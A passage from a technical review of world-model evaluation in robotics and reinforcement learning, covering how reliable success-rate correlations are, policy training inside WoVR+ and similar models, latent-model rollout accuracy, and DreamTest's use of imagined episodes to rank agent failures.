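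The 1,440 rollouts make each success rate fairly precise, but the correlation is calculated from only six points. If those points are treated as independent, a rough 95% interval for a correlation of 0.97 runs from 0.75 to 0.997. With six points, a rank correlation of 0.94 means that the two rankings differ by one swap of neighbouring points.

Differences in task difficulty can also produce high correlations. If one task is hard for every policy and another is easy, a model that captures only task difficulty will show strong agreement, even if it can't tell the policies apart. Six pairs contain only three comparisons of two policies on the same task, and guessing would get all three right one time in eight. The 24 conditions in the DreamTrue test contain 36 such comparisons, but each is based on ten episodes per policy, too few to reliably separate policies whose success rates differ by 20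 points.

A correlation also ignores errors in the overall level. A model that predicts every success rate 20 points too high still has a correlation of 1 with the true rates. That error is harmless when choosing between policies, but not when deciding whether one is good enough to use.

Policy shift may cause different errors for different policies. Quevedo and colleagues had a vision-language model, GPT-4o, judge success in the generated videos. The resulting success estimates were too low for actions like those in the training data and too high for unfamiliar ones, although the ranking of the policies was still correct. Both errors favour a new policy when it is compared with the one that produced the data. Extra rollouts reduce the noise in this comparison but not the bias.

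Agreement also depends on the length of the rollout. One task in *WoVR+* was to pack a phone in four stages, which took about 700 control steps. When the model generated the whole task from the beginning, it increasingly overestimated how often the later stages succeeded, and objects drifted or disappeared. The estimates were much closer to the real success rates when each stage started from recorded observations.

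### Training a policy inside the model

The strongest evidence that a world model is useful is how well a policy trained inside it performs outside it. In the RoboTwin simulator, Zhou and colleagues changed only the world model and kept the starting policy, reward model and training method fixed. The table shows success from 256 random starting states. Fidelity is measured on head-camera video under the exploring policy's actions, and a lower Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) means better video.

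| Policy trained in | PSNR | FVD | Success, adjusting a bottle | Success, clicking a bell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | – | 70.7% | 72.7% |
| Ctrl-World | 16.0 | 198 | 76.6% | 78.5% |
| WoVR, adapted to three cameras | 16.1 | 145 | 83.2% | 90.6% |
| WoVR+ | 18.6 | 107 | 91.8% | 93.8% |
| The simulator itself, trained to convergence | – | – | 94.5% | 98.8% |

In this comparison, the models with lower video error also produced better policies on both tasks. Three models are too few to show which kind of fidelity matters, and the first two have nearly the same PSNR. On real robots, training inside WoVR+ raised the average success rate over six tasks from 39.2% to 55.8%, with 20 trials per task before and after. That test included no other world model.

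Even this measure depends on how people use the model as well as on the model itself. For the phone task, Zhou and colleagues trained policies in the same world model with several schedules and ran each policy 20 times on the robot. The starting policy succeeded in 30% of trials, and training on full-length rollouts raised this to between 50% and 55%. Starting rollouts at the beginning of each stage gave 75% when all four stages got equal practice. It gave 20% when each stage got practice in proportion to how often full-length rollouts reached it, because the last stage then got too little practice. Huang's two planners also produced very different results with the same model.

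A successful agent can also have an inaccurate world model. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) found that some agents that predict future latent states earned high rewards despite inaccurate rollouts. One such agent, TD-MPC2, also learns separate networks for the policy and the expected reward. When the researchers removed these networks and planned with the learned dynamics alone, the versions with accurate rollouts performed as well as before. Rewards fell sharply on two simple balancing and swing-up tasks with camera input, where the rollouts were inaccurate. On a third task, reaching for a target, one step of prediction was enough.

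Across the 30 tasks that one TD-MPC2 agent was trained on, the rank correlation between reward and rollout accuracy was −0.11 (p = 0.56). The tasks vary in difficulty, so this doesn't show that improving the rollouts on a given task would be useless. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also planned with a perfect simulator to which they added increasing noise, and reward fell along with rollout accuracy. Rollout accuracy matters to the extent that the agent relies on the rollouts.

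### Finding failures with inaccurate rollouts

Some uses only require a world model to rank candidates correctly. In *DREAMTEST*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for situations in which a trained agent fails, such as a parking layout that makes it crash. Running every candidate in a full simulator is slow, so they train a world model on the agent's training log and use it to generate several imagined episodes for each candidate. They score each candidate by its average predicted failure, then run only the highest-scoring ones in the simulator to check whether the failures are real.

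The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve for the ranking. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores the overall failure rate. The trajectory errors are root mean squared errors after 30 steps, in standardised units.

| | Parking | Walking humanoid | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory error, imagined episodes | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Trajectory error, average training episode | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
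| Ranking, DreamTest | 0.120 | 0.198 | 0.422 |
| Ranking, best of five models without rollouts | 0.061 | 0.177 | 0.304 |
| Ranking, random | 0.014 | 0.066 | 0.128 |

For the humanoid and the car, the imagined trajectories are only about 10% more accurate than predicting the average training episode. The imagined car sometimes keeps driving past the point where the real one crashes. The scores still rank real failures much better than chance, and better on average than models that predict failure directly from the configuration. With 50 simulator runs, the best search using DreamTest found on average 14.5, 21.5 and 12.2 new failures in the three tasks, compared with 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8 for the best competing method. The difference for the humanoid could be due to chance.

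When Xu and colleagues replaced the rollouts with a classifier that used the same model's representation of the configuration, the ranking got significantly worse for parking and driving, but not for the humanoid. A humanoid's starting posture largely determines whether it falls, so simulating the episode adds little.

Drift does little harm here if it affects failing and safe configurations about equally, because the scores then keep their order. Training oversampled failures, so the scores aren't failure probabilities and the model can't be used to estimate how often the agent will crash.

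### Choosing a measure for a decision

The studies measure different things, and each measure supports a different kind of decision.

| Decision | Suitable measure | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Use one model for many tasks, some not yet known | MMD or energy distance for each plan, on whole trajectories | Small errors near a sharp cost |
| Check that generated video follows the commands | Pixel error under recorded actions | Rewards blur, and ignores actions outside the log |
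| Choose between policies without robot trials | Agreement of success rates within each task | Few pairs, and a bias towards unfamiliar policies |
| Decide which situations to test first | Ranking of confirmed failures | The score isn't a failure rate |
| Plan or train with the model | True cost of the resulting plan or policy | The result also depends on the planner or training method |

When the cost is known in advance, an evaluator can skip the search over all functions and compare the average cost of real and generated trajectories under the same plans. This works even for collisions and other sharp costs, where the MMD bound doesn't apply. Censored scores follow the same reasoning, and the task-matched version was the only score in the portfolio experiment to pick the right model. But logged plans leave out the plans that an optimiser would prefer, so the evaluator also has to run some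 of those for real. In Huang's experiment, only running the chosen commands revealed that the cost exceeded the simulator's own by 0.006 for the mixture with consistency training, 0.28 for the Gaussian and 0.47 for the exact routes.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is still useful when success rates in the model and on the robot differ. A 15-point gap doesn't show what went wrong, but the MMD witness function can point to the trajectories responsible, such as grasps in which the object moves with the gripper even though the gripper missed it.
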